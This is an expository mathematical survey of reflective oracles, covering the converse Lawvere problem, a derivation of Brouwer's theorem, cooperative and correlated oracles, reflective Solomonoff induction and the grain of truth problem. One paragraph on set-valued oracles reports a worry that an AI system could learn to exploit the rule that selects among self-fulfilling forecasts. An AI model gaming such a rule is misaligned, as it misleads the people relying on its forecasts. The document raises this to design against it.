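If some g has no fixed point, the table must be missing a row. For example, the function that swaps 0 and 1 has no fixed point, so no table of 0s and 1s has a row for every function from its labels to {0, 1}. This is Cantor's theorem that a set always has more subsets than members.

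Higuchi shows that if we admit all functions, a complete table exists only when Y has a single member, because on any larger set some function maps every member to a different one. The theorem is more informative when we admit only certain functions, such as the continuous or the computable ones. The table then need only contain the admitted functions, but h must be one of them.

### The converse problem

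By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous function from [0,1] to itself has a fixed point. Seeking an explanation for this, Garrabrant (2018) asked in *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, which first appeared in March 2017, whether there is a topological space X and a continuous table E(x, y) with entries in [0,1] in which every continuous function from X to [0,1] appears as a row.

The question came from a model of agents that observe one another. Each agent sees one other agent and takes action A with a probability that depends on the agent it sees, so its policy is a function from the space X of agents to [0,1]. Garrabrant wanted a small change in an agent to change its policy only slightly, and every continuous policy to belong to some agent. Garrabrant also wanted to unify two groups of fixed-point theorems. The first group includes the results of Cantor and Gödel, which Lawvere's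 theorem covers. The second includes Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems, which are used to prove that Nash equilibria and reflective oracles exist.

The usual diagonal objection does not apply because it needs a continuous function with no fixed point, and every continuous function from [0,1] to itself has one. If we replaced [0,1] with a circle, the objection would work, since a nontrivial rotation moves every point.

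Garrabrant also reports an argument by Sam Eisenstat that no one-to-one correspondence between the agents in X and the space of their policies can be continuous in both directions. If one were, Lawvere's proof would give a fixed point that varied continuously with the function g. Let g(y) = y + t, clipped to [0, 1]. The only fixed point is 1 when t is slightly positive and 0 when t is slightly negative, so the fixed point cannot vary continuously with g.

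A complete table may not exist even when every allowed function from the set of entries to itself has a fixed point. Ordered sets with order-preserving functions are an example. The only function from {0, 1} to itself without a fixed point swaps 0 and 1, which reverses the order, so every order-preserving function has a fixed point. But Trimble proves in *Cantor's theorem for posets* that no ordered set has a complete table with entries in {0, 1}.

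### A complete table of computable functions

*Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (SamEisenstat, 30 November 2017) answers a version of the question with computability in place of continuity. In this version, the labels are whole numbers, which serve both as inputs and as code numbers for machines. The AI Alignment Forum republished the post a year later.

A function f from the whole numbers to [0,1] is O-computable if some machine with oracle O, given any n, almost surely halts and outputs 1 with probability f(n) and 0 otherwise. The machine represents f(n) as the bias of a coin, so it does not need to output the number itself.

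No program can compute every entry of a table of this kind for all ordinary programs that always halt and output whole numbers. If one could, another program could add 1 to each diagonal entry and produce a row that is missing from the table. A universal Turing machine avoids this contradiction because some of the programs it runs never halt, which leaves gaps in the table.

Given a reflective oracle O, the post's main lemma turns any machine i into a machine τ(i) that almost surely halts with output 0 or 1, and gives each output at least as often as machine i does. The new machine uses the coin-flipping procedure that samples from machine i's completion. Let E(i, n) be the probability that τ(i) outputs 1 on input n. The table E is O-computable, and its rows include every O-computable function. If machine i already halts almost surely with output 0 or 1, its two output probabilities sum to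 1, so τ(i) must have the same probabilities and row i is the function that machine i computes.

In the comments on *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem*, a reader asked why the post did not call this the "utm property", the standard name for having a universal machine. Eisenstat agreed that the term applied, and explained that a small group of researchers had used "converse Lawvere" for the topological problem.

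We can now try to build a missing row. Let a machine take n, run τ(n) on n and output the opposite of the result. It computes 1 − E(n, n), so it must be some row a, and

E(a, a) = 1 − E(a, a).

The equation E(a, a) = 1 − E(a, a) gives E(a, a) = 1/2, the fixed point of 1 − y, when entries can take any value in [0,1]. If entries had to be 0 or 1, the equation would have no solution, which is the same contradiction that the liar machine creates for a deterministic oracle.

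A discontinuous function can still lack a fixed point. Let g(y) be 1 if y is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. A machine can query the oracle on whether τ(n) outputs 1 on input n with probability above 1/2, then output the opposite answer. This computes g(E(n, n)) except when the probability is exactly 1/2, where the oracle may randomise. On its own code number, the machine behaves like the liar machine and outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so it fails to compute g there.

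The same table also solves a stronger version of the problem. For any O-computable rule e that assigns a function e(i) to each code number i, the recursion theorem gives a machine i that computes e(i), so e(i) is row i of the table. In the model of agents, even if a rule makes an agent's policy depend on the agent's own code, some agent follows the rule.

### Computing a continuous function

To derive Brouwer's theorem, we need machines that compute functions of real numbers. A real number p has infinitely many digits, so a machine cannot read all of it. SamEisenstat instead gives the machine a second oracle P that compares p with rational thresholds. P returns 1 if the threshold is below p and 0 if it is above p, and may return either if they are equal. For a point in a cube, P does this for each coordinate. The machine must output 1 with the right probability no matter how P behaves when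 a threshold equals a coordinate.

Every continuous function is computable with the help of some deterministic oracle, though not every one is computable by an ordinary program. For a continuous function h from a cube to [0,1], this oracle stores, for each box and interval with rational endpoints, whether h maps the whole box into the interval. There are countably many such pairs, so the answers fit in a table.

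Given a point p, the machine keeps a box around p and an interval that contains h(p), starting with the whole cube and the interval [0,1]. At each stage it searches for a box inside the current one such that P's answers place p in the new box and the table shows that h maps the new box into the lower or upper two-thirds of the current interval.

- If h maps the box into the lower two-thirds, the machine outputs 0 with probability 1/3 and otherwise continues with that part of the interval.
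- If h maps the box into the upper two-thirds, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1/3 and otherwise continues with that part.

Suppose h(y) = y² and p = 0.7, so the machine should output 1 with probability 0.49. The box from 0.5 to 0.8 contains p, and h maps it onto the interval from 0.25 to 0.64. This image lies in the lower two-thirds of [0,1], so the machine outputs 0 with probability 1/3 and otherwise continues with the interval from 0 to 2/3. The image of the same box lies in the upper two-thirds of that interval, from 2/9 to 2/3, so the machine outputs 1 with probability 1/3 and otherwise continues. It stops after three stages on average.

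The two parts of the interval overlap so that the search always ends. If the machine divided the interval into halves and h(p) lay exactly in the middle, there might be no box around p that h mapped into one half, and the search would never end. With overlapping parts, h(p) always lies either strictly inside one part or at an end of the whole interval. In both cases, because h is continuous, it maps any small enough box around p into a single part.

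Ties in P cause another difficulty. If p lies on the edge of the current box, every smaller box that contains p may need a favourable answer at the tie. P has already given that answer once, so it has positive probability, and repeated queries almost surely produce it again. The machine never checked the edges of the cube itself, so this reasoning doesn't cover them. If a coordinate of p is exactly 0, P may always answer 0 at threshold 0, and the search as printed can run forever. Skipping the queries at thresholds 0 and 1 fixes this, since every coordinate is already known to lie in [0, 1].

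### The derivation of Brouwer's theorem

Let h be a continuous map from the m-dimensional cube to itself. The published statement of the theorem omits "continuous", but the proof requires continuity.

1. Take the table that makes h computable, and a reflective oracle O for machines that can also read this table. The existence proof still works for such machines, because looking up a fixed entry is just another ordinary step of computation.
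2. Let each whole number n encode a list of m machines, n₁, …, n_m. Let D(n) be the point of the cube with coordinates E(n₁, n), …, E(n_m, n).
3. Define g(n) = h(D(n)). Each coordinate of g is O-computable, because O's answers about the machines τ(n₁), …, τ(n_m) on input n can serve as the oracle P for the point D(n).
4. Since the table E is complete, each coordinate of g is one of its rows. Call these rows i₁, …, i_m, and let i be the number that encodes this list.
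5. The coordinates of D(i) are E(i₁, i), …, E(i_m, i), which are the coordinates of g(i). So D(i) = g(i) = h(D(i)), and D(i) is a fixed point of h.

Step 3 depends on the reflectivity condition because a reflective oracle's answers describe an output probability in exactly the form that the program for h accepts for a real number.

In two dimensions, let h(y₁, y₂) = (y₂, 1 − y₁), which rotates the unit square by 90 degrees. The first machine copies the second's output, and the second outputs the opposite of the first's, like the players in Matching Pennies. Both therefore output 1 with probability 1/2, so the fixed point is the centre of the square.

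### What a circular proof can show

As SamEisenstat acknowledges, the derivation is circular as a proof of Brouwer's theorem, because the proof that reflective oracles exist uses Kakutani's theorem, which generalises Brouwer's. But it does show that some such theorem was needed, since any other existence proof that works for machines that can read an arbitrary fixed table would also prove Brouwer's theorem.

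The derivation also shows that the difficulty of finding a fixed point lies in obtaining the oracle. Given a program for h, steps 2 to 5 construct the machines i₁, …, i_m explicitly, and a binary search with the oracle then finds the coordinates of a fixed point to any precision. An ordinary program cannot always do this. *The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024) cites a result of Orevkov which implies that, in a mathematical world where everything is computable, some continuous map from a square to itself has no fixed point.

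### The topological question since 2017

SamEisenstat left Garrabrant's original question open. In the discussion of Garrabrant's post, a commenter, AlexMennen, had already written up proofs by David Simmons that no locally compact Polish space works. (The topology of a Polish space comes from a complete distance measure, and countably many of its points come arbitrarily close to all the others.) Simmons also ruled out every space with a distance measure if "continuous" is strengthened to "uniformly continuous", meaning that the precision required in the input does not depend on the point. Given any uniformly continuous table, he constructed a function that needs more precise input than any row does, so the function cannot be a row.

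McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, claims that no topological space has the required property if its space of policies has a suitable topology. The short proof works in a restricted model of mathematics containing only what is computable from certain data. Lawvere's argument is constructive, so the table would provide fixed points inside this model. McCallum then looks for a contradiction by using a continuous function from [0,1] to itself that has no fixed point in the model.

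This last step appears to fail, because no such function exists. If a function has a rational fixed point, the model contains it. Otherwise, a program can find a fixed point by repeated halving, comparing each rational midpoint with its image. Orevkov's example requires a square rather than an interval. McCallum's conclusion may still be true, but the published argument doesn't establish it. Higuchi's survey, revised in October 2026, describes McCallum's work without reproducing its proofs.

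McCallum also claims a positive result for a set of agents with two topologies, a finer one for agents as deciders and a coarser one for agents as things observed. The agents are bit strings of uncountable length, and McCallum concedes that this space may be too large for practical applications.

Bauer and Hanson come closer to the setting SamEisenstat had hoped for, where computability defines all the admissible functions. They construct a topos, a mathematical universe with its own logic, in which a single list indexed by the whole numbers contains every function from the whole numbers to [0,1]. This list is a complete table, so Brouwer's theorem follows from Lawvere's inside the topos, but the law of excluded middle and the axiom of countable choice both fail there. The whole numbers also aren't the kind of topological space Garrabrant asked for, because in ordinary mathematics they have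 no such table.

Bauer and Hanson's construction starts from a list of real numbers between 0 and 1 that Joseph Miller discovered. If program n computes a real number in that range from the list, and gets the same number however the entries are written out, then that number is entry n of the list. Cantor's method of finding a missing number does not contradict this, because its result depends on how the entries are written. Bauer and Hanson follow Miller in using a generalisation of Kakutani's theorem to prove that the list exists, so their route to Brouwer's theorem is also circular.

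## Many reflective oracles and the choice among them

The derivation of Brouwer's theorem works with any suitable reflective oracle, but how well players do in a game can depend on which one they use. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails. Each gets utility 0.4 if their choices match, plus 0.2 for choosing heads. If the other player chooses heads with probability s, heads is worth 0.4s + 0.2 and tails is worth 0.4(1 − s). Heads is therefore better if s is above 1/4, and tails if s is below 1/4.

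If both players use the oracle to choose the better action, the reflectivity condition permits three solutions:

| Solution | Each player's probability of heads | Each player's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose heads | 1 | 0.6 |
| Both choose tails | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both randomise | 1/4 | 0.3 |

Each solution extends to a complete reflective oracle, by the theorem that lets us fix some answers in advance. The players therefore receive twice the payoff with some reflective oracles as with others.

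A single oracle may give different solutions for two copies of the same game. We can make the second copy by adding idle instructions to all the programs in the game, and these new programs have their own entries in the oracle's table. The programs in each copy query the oracle only about one another, so the oracle's answers can lead the players to heads in one copy and tails in the other.

### Averages and jumps

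Averaging the first two solutions would make each player choose heads with probability 1/2. But 1/2 is above 1/4, so the oracle would have to answer heads every time. As with the truth-teller machine, the average of two reflective oracles is not reflective, so the set of reflective oracles is not convex.

*A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* points out that there may also be no continuous way to choose a reflective oracle as a machine's numerical parameters change. For example, in the coordination game, let b be the bonus for heads, where a negative b means a bonus of −b for tails. If b is above 0.4, both players must choose heads, and if b is below −0.4, both must choose tails. Between these values there are three solutions: heads, tails, and choosing heads with probability 1/2 − 1.25b.

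As b rises from −0.5 to 0.5, the probability of heads must go from 0 to 1. The only solution between 0 and 1 falls as b rises, so any rule for choosing the oracle must jump at some value of b. This makes it hard for players to reason about changing their own programs, since a tiny change may switch everyone to a different equilibrium.

### Distributions that depend on the oracle

The choice of oracle also affects which probability distributions machines can compute. Because an oracle can complete a looping machine in any way, Wyeth and colleagues conclude that every distribution is computable with some reflective oracle. For example, for any number r between 0 and 1, even an uncomputable one, some reflective oracle lets a machine simulate a coin that lands heads with probability r. No single oracle works for every r, because there are uncountably many values of r but only countably many machines.

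Any distribution that an ordinary program can estimate is computable with every reflective oracle. Each reflective oracle also makes some other distributions computable, but these may differ between oracles. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether at least one of these others is computable with every reflective oracle.

Any distribution that is computable with every reflective oracle can apparently also be estimated by an ordinary program without an oracle. The argument uses the same tree of finite tables as the one for low oracles. Such a distribution would be computable from every endless path through the tree, and a standard result called cone avoidance implies that anything computable from every such path is computable without one.

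### Drawing the whole oracle at random

*A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* restores convexity by drawing a complete set of definite answers at random. Each machine's query lists several options, and the value of each option depends on the whole set of answers. The distribution over these sets is reflective if every answer that can occur has the highest expected value among the query's options, given that it has occurred.

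In the coordination game with a bonus of 0.2, suppose we draw the answer heads for both players with probability w, and tails for both otherwise. A player who receives heads infers that the other did too, so choosing heads is worth 0.6 and choosing tails is worth 0. A player who receives tails expects 0.4 from choosing tails and 0.2 from choosing heads. Both answers are correct, so every w from 0 to 1 gives a reflective distribution.

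The same reasoning shows that any mixture of two reflective distributions is reflective. If an answer can occur under both, conditioning the mixture on that answer gives a mixture of the two conditional distributions. The answer has the highest expected value under each of them, so it also has the highest expected value under their mixture. If the answer can occur under only one distribution, conditioning the mixture on it gives that distribution's conditional distribution.

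At least one reflective distribution always exists. To prove this, we consider only distributions that draw the answers to different queries independently, and apply Kakutani's theorem to their probabilities.

Reflective distributions also remove the jump in the coordination game. Any w is allowed when b is between −0.4 and 0.4, so w can rise steadily from 0 to 1 over that range.

If the queries depend continuously on some parameters, the map from parameters to the set of reflective distributions meets the conditions of Kakutani's theorem. We already know that each set is non-empty and convex. To check that the graph is closed, suppose that a sequence of parameters and a sequence of reflective distributions for those parameters both converge. If an answer has positive probability in the limit, then from some point in the sequence onwards it also has positive probability, and so has the highest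 expected value given that it occurred. These expected values vary continuously, so the answer is still correct in the limit. This result may let players reason about how their policies affect the equilibrium they play.

The model covers much less than an ordinary reflective oracle. It allows only finitely many machines, all of which must provably halt, and a machine's query cannot depend on the answer to that same query. This last restriction excludes both the liar and the truth-teller. Approximate correlated equilibria can be computed in polynomial time, and the post conjectures that approximately reflective distributions can be too. But a convex set of solutions still leaves open which one to use. The coordination game, for example, had three solutions before and now has one for every w.

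### Choosing a solution that is good for the players

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) introduces joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. It proposes choosing a reflective oracle according to the players' interests. Each player is a machine with a utility function, and the oracle should lead to a Pareto optimum, an outcome where no player can do better without another doing worse. In the coordination game, this rule selects heads for both players.

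The main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player cooperates with the same probability as the other. A program can do this by sampling from the other program's completion. Any shared probability from 0 to 1 is then consistent, and under a cooperative oracle both players cooperate with probability 1.

The rule only selects among consistent solutions, so it cannot make programs cooperate if their code rules that out. Two players who each choose their best action still defect, because mutual defection is the only solution. The same is true if the first player cooperates with the same probability as the second, and the second cooperates with a probability 0.01 lower than the first, or never if that would be negative.

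Ordinary Pareto optimality doesn't work when applied to all machines at once. For every machine with a utility function, there is another with the opposite preferences, so every improvement for one makes the other worse off. Suppose a jailer in the prisoner's dilemma wants both prisoners to serve as much time as possible. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation helps both prisoners but makes the jailer worse off, so mutual defection counts as Pareto optimal.

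Cooperative oracles therefore use a stratified version, which takes account of who depends on whom. A player depends on every machine that its program or its utility function queries the oracle about, and on every machine that those machines depend on. A change of oracle counts as an improvement for a player if it meets three conditions:

- The player is better off.
- Nobody the player depends on is worse off.
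- Nobody who does not depend on the player is affected.

The jailer's utility depends on the prisoners, but the prisoners don't depend on the jailer. A change can therefore count as an improvement for the prisoners even if it makes the jailer worse off. The third condition prevents the oracle from improving one game at the expense of players in an unrelated game.

With infinitely many players, there may be no oracle that is optimal in this sense for all of them. A second post in the *Cooperative Oracles* series therefore also allows limits of stratified optima. These limits are needed only when there is an infinite chain of players, each depending on the next.

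The definition of dependence is also crude, since it counts any oracle call, even one whose answer the program ignores. The introductory post itself calls the definition "clunky".

Pareto optimality may also leave several solutions. In an example from the *Cooperative Oracles* post on bargaining, player 2 always cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both players accept any outcome where player 2 cooperates. Every such outcome is Pareto optimal, whatever player 1 does, so the result depends on a choice that the theory does not specify. *Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure for finding a Pareto-optimal equilibrium in games with any finite number of players and moves.

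### Responses that do not form a convex set

A compactness argument shows that cooperative oracles exist, but not which outcomes they can produce in a particular game. Studying the players' strategies directly would be easier. We could assign each player a set of acceptable responses to the others' strategies, use Kakutani's theorem to show that equilibria exist, and choose a Pareto-optimal one. We would then need a reflective oracle that makes the programs play that equilibrium.

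The proof that such an oracle exists assumes that each player's strategy varies continuously with the others' strategies. This excludes best replies in Matching Pennies, where a player switches from always heads to always tails as the opponent's probability of heads passes 1/2. The proof covers only players who make this switch continuously, even if very quickly.

We could try to avoid this assumption by using the oracle's freedom at ties to produce the whole set of acceptable responses. This works for a player who makes one oracle call and plays the answer, because the answer probability can take any value from 0 to 1, but it can fail for a player who makes two calls.

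Suppose player A flips a fair coin, and player B queries the oracle on (A, 1/2), which returns 1 with probability x. B plays move 3 if the answer is 0. If the answer is 1, B repeats the query, then plays move 1 if the second answer is 1 and move 2 if it is 0. B therefore plays moves 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities x², x(1 − x) and 1 − x.

| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
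| x = 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Average of these two | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| x ≈ 0.791 | 0.625 | 0.166 | 0.209 |

No oracle can produce the average, because move 1 has probability 0.625 only when x is about 0.791, and that value gives the other moves the wrong probabilities. B's possible responses form a non-convex curve, so Kakutani's theorem does not apply to them.

Reflective oracles still exist for players like B, because the 2015 proof does not use these sets of responses. The difficulty is getting from a chosen equilibrium of strategies to an oracle that produces it.

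### Reporting every answer in a set

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, proposes a way to avoid choosing a single forecast when the forecast influences the event it predicts. Suppose a founder asks for the probability that her startup will succeed, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be correct if announced. Heitzig worries that an AI system could learn to exploit whatever rule selects one of these numbers.

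The proposed oracle instead returns a set C of probabilities. Its readers may adopt and act on any part of C, and C must contain exactly the probabilities that could result. Several sets may meet this condition, but a smallest one always exists, and the oracle returns it. The proof uses the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which relies on order instead of continuity. This theorem identifies a particular fixed point, whereas Kakutani's theorem proves only that one exists.

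The smallest set always includes the probability of success if the oracle gives no answer, but it may omit some self-consistent forecasts. Heitzig also gives a version that includes every self-consistent forecast.

We cannot apply this directly to reflective oracles, because their machines take a single answer, 0 or 1. We would have to specify what each machine does with a set of answers. In the coordination game, the players would also still have to coordinate by themselves if the set contained both heads and tails.

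### Sharing an oracle

Even a good rule for choosing an oracle helps players coordinate only if they all use the same oracle. They must also ask about the same programs, since one oracle can give different answers about two copies of the same game.

Wyeth and colleagues doubt that this assumption can be justified in general, though they see some connection with real reasoning. People should model others as having roughly the same computing power as themselves. Because that power is limited, their reasoning about one another's reasoning must stop somewhere, and a reflective oracle is one possible model of how it stops. But this does not explain why two people's reasoning would stop at the same answer.

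Players could in principle share a reflective oracle by running the same search to approximate one. The search always settles on the same oracle if we fix the list of queries and the order in which it tries tables. The players would have to agree on both in advance, and at any finite stage they could not tell how close their current answers were to the final ones.

The assumption is more plausible for a single agent that predicts its own behaviour. Wyeth and colleagues think it sensible for such an agent to use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment. The environment need not use an oracle, as long as its behaviour is computable with the agent's oracle. More speculatively, they suggest that members of a common culture, or subagents within one mind, might share an oracle.

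A lone predictor has no other agents to coordinate with, but its oracle still determines which hypotheses it can consider. Kusum fixes one reflective oracle and defines the class of hypotheses relative to it. The results therefore hold for any choice of reflective oracle, but the class of hypotheses they cover depends on that choice.

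## Predictors and players that belong to the class they reason about

The machines that can query a given reflective oracle define a class of probability distributions over sequences. One member of this class predicts almost as well as any other member, and machines with the oracle can compute its forecasts and use them to build new hypotheses. Solomonoff induction has no such predictor, because the programs it considers cannot compute the best predictor's forecasts.

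### The mismatch in Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff's 1964 predictor is a weighted average of hypotheses. Each hypothesis ν in the class gets a positive weight w(ν), hypotheses with shorter programs get larger weights, and the weights sum to at most 1. The predictor gives a string h the probability ξ(h), the sum of w(ν)ν(h) over all ν. After seeing h, it predicts that the next bit is 1 with probability ξ(h1)/ξ(h).

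No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(h) is at least w(ν)ν(h) for every ν, a property called dominance. It limits how much ξ's loss can exceed ν's. A predictor's loss on each bit is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. If ν has weight 1/8, ξ's total loss exceeds ν's by at most 3 bits, however long the sequence is. If ν generates the sequence, ξ's forecasts also converge to ν's with probability 1.

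No program can list all computable distributions, as Kusum explains, though they seem a natural choice of class. A program can list all probabilistic machines, including those that sometimes stop producing output. These machines define semimeasures, and a program can approximate their mixture from below. But a forecast is a ratio of two such approximations. A rise in the numerator raises the forecast and a rise in the denominator lowers it, so the program never obtains a reliable bound in either direction, and the forecasts are only limit computable.

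A machine that uses these forecasts may therefore be outside the class, and the guarantee does not cover sequences it helps produce. Adding a deterministic oracle only moves the problem up a level, as we saw with the Turing jump.

### A mixture inside the class

A reflective oracle removes the mismatch by completion. We list all the machines that use the oracle and replace each with its completion, whose forecasts a machine can estimate. If the weights sum to 1 and a program can estimate them, a machine can also sample from the mixture. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor proved this in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (2015) with rejection sampling. Given a history h, the sampler works as follows:

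1. Draw a machine at random according to the weights.
2. Sample bits from its completion and compare them with h.
3. If they all match, output the next bit. Otherwise, start again.

For example, suppose a machine that always outputs 1 and a fair coin each have weight 1/2. If the history is 11, an attempt succeeds with probability 5/8, and the sampler outputs 1 with probability 0.9, which is the mixture's forecast.

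The method fails for the weights that Solomonoff induction normally uses, which halve with each extra bit of program length. A program can approximate these weights only from below, and they sum to less than 1. If they sum to 0.9, each draw has a 10 percent chance of never finishing. When the mixture gives the history a probability of 0.001, the sampler outputs a bit only about 1 percent of the time, because it usually hits an endless draw before it finds a match. The oracle would then supply most of the forecast, and the predictor could predict far worse than the mixture.

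Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a machine Q that refers to its own completion. Let ξ now be the completion of Q. Given a history h, Q outputs the bit b with probability

(sum of w(ν)ν(hb) over all ν in the class) / ξ(h).

Q can obtain its own description by the recursion theorem. The denominator ξ(h) is a product of Q's completed forecasts at histories shorter than h, so Q can estimate it to any precision by querying the oracle about itself, without running itself. Q can approximate the numerator from below, so it can also compute increasing lower bounds on the quotient. A machine can sample from such bounds by labelling pieces of an interval, as in the construction for larger alphabets.

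Completion never lowers an output probability. The completed probability of hb is therefore at least ξ(h) times the fraction above. The two copies of ξ(h) cancel, which leaves

ξ(hb) ≥ sum of w(ν)ν(hb) over all ν in the class.

So ξ belongs to the class and dominates every member. The same inequality for h ensures that Q's two output probabilities never sum to more than 1. The denominator is never 0 because the class contains a fair coin.

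Suppose the machine that always outputs 1 has weight 1/2, the fair coin has weight 1/4, and the remaining 1/4 is missing. Q's first output is 1 with probability 5/8 and 0 with probability 1/8, and otherwise Q never halts. The oracle's cutoff can be anywhere from 5/8 to 7/8. Suppose it is 3/4. The mixture gives the string 11 probability 9/16, so after a first 1, Q outputs another 1 with probability (9/16)/(3/4) = 3/4. The completed probability of 11 is therefore at least 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, as required. With a cutoff of 7/8, Q would output the second 1 with probability 9/14, and the product would again be 9/16.

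### Learning a rule for only the even bits

Machines with the oracle can estimate ξ's forecasts, so any hypothesis a program can compute from those forecasts also belongs to the class. Kusum uses this closure property to show that ξ learns rules that cover only part of a sequence.

Suppose every even bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, but the odd bits follow no computable pattern. The usual guarantee may not apply, because the class may not contain a hypothesis that generates the whole sequence. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed in 2011 that the ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn the rule for the even bits. They used the predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd bits so that, at infinitely many even positions, the probability it gives to the correct bit stays below a fixed number less than 1. A normalised version, which redistributes the missing probability, learns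 every computable rule of this kind.

For the reflective predictor, Kusum constructs a hypothesis ν to compare with ξ. At even positions, ν gives probability 1 to a repeat of the previous bit. At odd positions, it copies ξ's forecast. By closure, ν belongs to the class, so ξ's total loss exceeds ν's by at most some constant c. ξ and ν have equal losses at odd positions, and ν has no loss at even positions. Therefore ξ's total loss at even positions, the sum of −log₂ ξ(correct bit | history), is at most c.

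If c is 20 bits, ξ can give the correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times. Because the total is finite, the probability ξ gives the correct even bit approaches 1, even if an adversary sees ξ's forecasts before choosing each odd bit. This argument does not work for the ordinary predictor, because its forecasts are too hard to compute to guarantee that ν belongs to its class.

The method also covers rules that only limit the next bit's probability to a range, which may depend on the history. The comparison hypothesis copies ξ's forecast when that forecast is in the range and otherwise uses the nearest end. Under every process that obeys the rule, ξ's forecasts approach the permitted ranges with probability 1. Kusum also bounds the expected number of errors. If the length of a program for the rule plus a fixed constant is 100 bits, the expected number of forecasts that miss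 the range by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,466. Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether their result extends to rules that give probabilities. Kusum proves that it does for the reflective predictor, but the question remains open for the ordinary one.

### Calibration on every sequence

Closure also makes ξ calibrated. When it repeatedly forecasts a probability near 0.7, close to 70 percent of the corresponding bits are 1s in the long run. If 80 percent were 1s instead, a comparison hypothesis could raise each forecast of 0.7 to 0.721 and copy ξ elsewhere. Its natural-log loss would be about 0.009 lower than ξ's per adjusted forecast on average, so its total advantage would eventually exceed any constant, which would contradict dominance.

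This result holds for every sequence, but only if the test gradually reduces the weight of forecasts toward the ends of a range. With a sharp boundary at 1/2, an adversary could defeat any predictor by outputting 1 whenever the forecast is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, because every forecast below 1/2 would then precede a 1. With gradual weights, forecasts just below and just above 1/2 count almost equally, so their errors can cancel.

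### A predictor that contains the whole class

Everything computable from ξ's forecasts belongs to the class, by closure. Dominance does not imply the converse, that every member is computable from the forecasts. Kusum shows that two distributions can give every string probabilities within a factor of 2 of each other even though one contains information that no program can extract from the other.

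Kusum therefore constructs a predictor that stores the other hypotheses' forecasts in its own. It assigns each of the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on to a pair of a hypothesis and a history. If the hypothesis in a pair forecasts p at the history in that pair, the new predictor forecasts 1/3 + p/3 at the history assigned to the pair. A program recovers p by multiplying this forecast by 3 and subtracting 1. For example, the predictor stores a forecast of 0.6 as 8/15.

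Each sequence begins with at most one of the special histories, so the construction changes at most one forecast along it. The changed forecasts lie between 1/3 and 2/3, so the new predictor gives every string at least a third of the probability that ξ does. It therefore still dominates the class, and every member is computable from its forecasts. To recover a member, a program may need to look up forecasts for histories that never occur. Kusum leaves open whether every member is also computable from the forecasts of the original ξ.

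### The grain of truth problem

In a game, the sequence to predict includes the choices of other players, who are also predicting. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied infinitely repeated games of this kind in 1993. Each player knows their own payoffs, sees everyone's past actions, and plays a best reply to their beliefs about the others' strategies. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium if each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive weight to the strategies that the others actually use.

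The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that includes the players' best replies to their beliefs over that class. Some small classes work. For example, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose every strategy in the class cooperates until some round t, or until anyone defects, and then defects forever. A player who expects the other to start defecting in round 10 may do best by starting in round 9, which is another strategy in the class. However, the only thing these players can learn about an opponent is when it will stop cooperating.

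The class of all strategies is uncountable, so no prior can give every member positive weight. The class of computable strategies has the same mismatch as Solomonoff induction, since a best reply to a mixture of computable strategies need not be computable.

### Why the impossibility results do not apply

John Nachbar (1997, 2005) proved that, for many repeated games, no class of strategies can meet all four of these conditions: players learn to predict one another, simple changes such as renaming the actions keep a strategy in the class, every player has an approximate best reply in the class, and the class satisfies purity. Purity requires each randomised strategy to have a deterministic counterpart in the class that only takes actions the original plays with at least some fixed positive probability.

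Wyeth and colleagues show that the strategies computable with a reflective oracle violate purity. If all the machines are listed as T₁, T₂ and so on, a strategy can query the oracle in round t on whether Tₜ would choose action 1 with probability above 1/2, then do the opposite. If Tₜ is deterministic, the strategy takes a different action from Tₜ in that round. Every deterministic strategy in the class is some Tₜ, so none can serve as this strategy's counterpart.

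Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) considered games in which nature changes each payoff by a small random real number. In Matching Pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value. After these changes, exact equality has probability zero, so the players don't randomise. They then either fail to predict each other or miss a chance to exploit a predictable opponent.

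The result of Wyeth and colleagues covers only computable payoffs. There are only countably many of these, so a random real-valued change to the payoffs almost surely produces payoffs that the theorem doesn't cover. For computable payoffs, the oracle can make the two expected values exactly equal. Each player's beliefs include machines that sometimes never halt, and how the oracle completes these machines slightly changes the value of each action.

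### Learning in a known game

In 2015, Fallenstein and colleagues used reflective oracles for players who already know one another's programs. In 2016, Leike and colleagues used them for players who have to learn, and were the first to solve the grain of truth problem for a large class, but they concentrated on unknown games. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2016 paper, write that it did not fully correctly state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one.

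The players' class contains every strategy that a machine can compute with a fixed reflective oracle, including every computable strategy. It also contains a dominant strategy ζ, by the construction of Q. Each player uses ζ as a model of each opponent, and a machine can estimate the probabilities of the resulting environment.

The player must then find a best reply over an infinite future. If each round counts half as much as the one before, everything after the next ten rounds makes up less than a thousandth of the total value. A machine can therefore estimate the value of each action to any precision by looking far enough ahead. An estimate cannot settle an exact tie, so the player compares actions with one oracle call, as in a one-shot game. The best reply is computable with the oracle, so it belongs to the class and ζ gives it positive weight.

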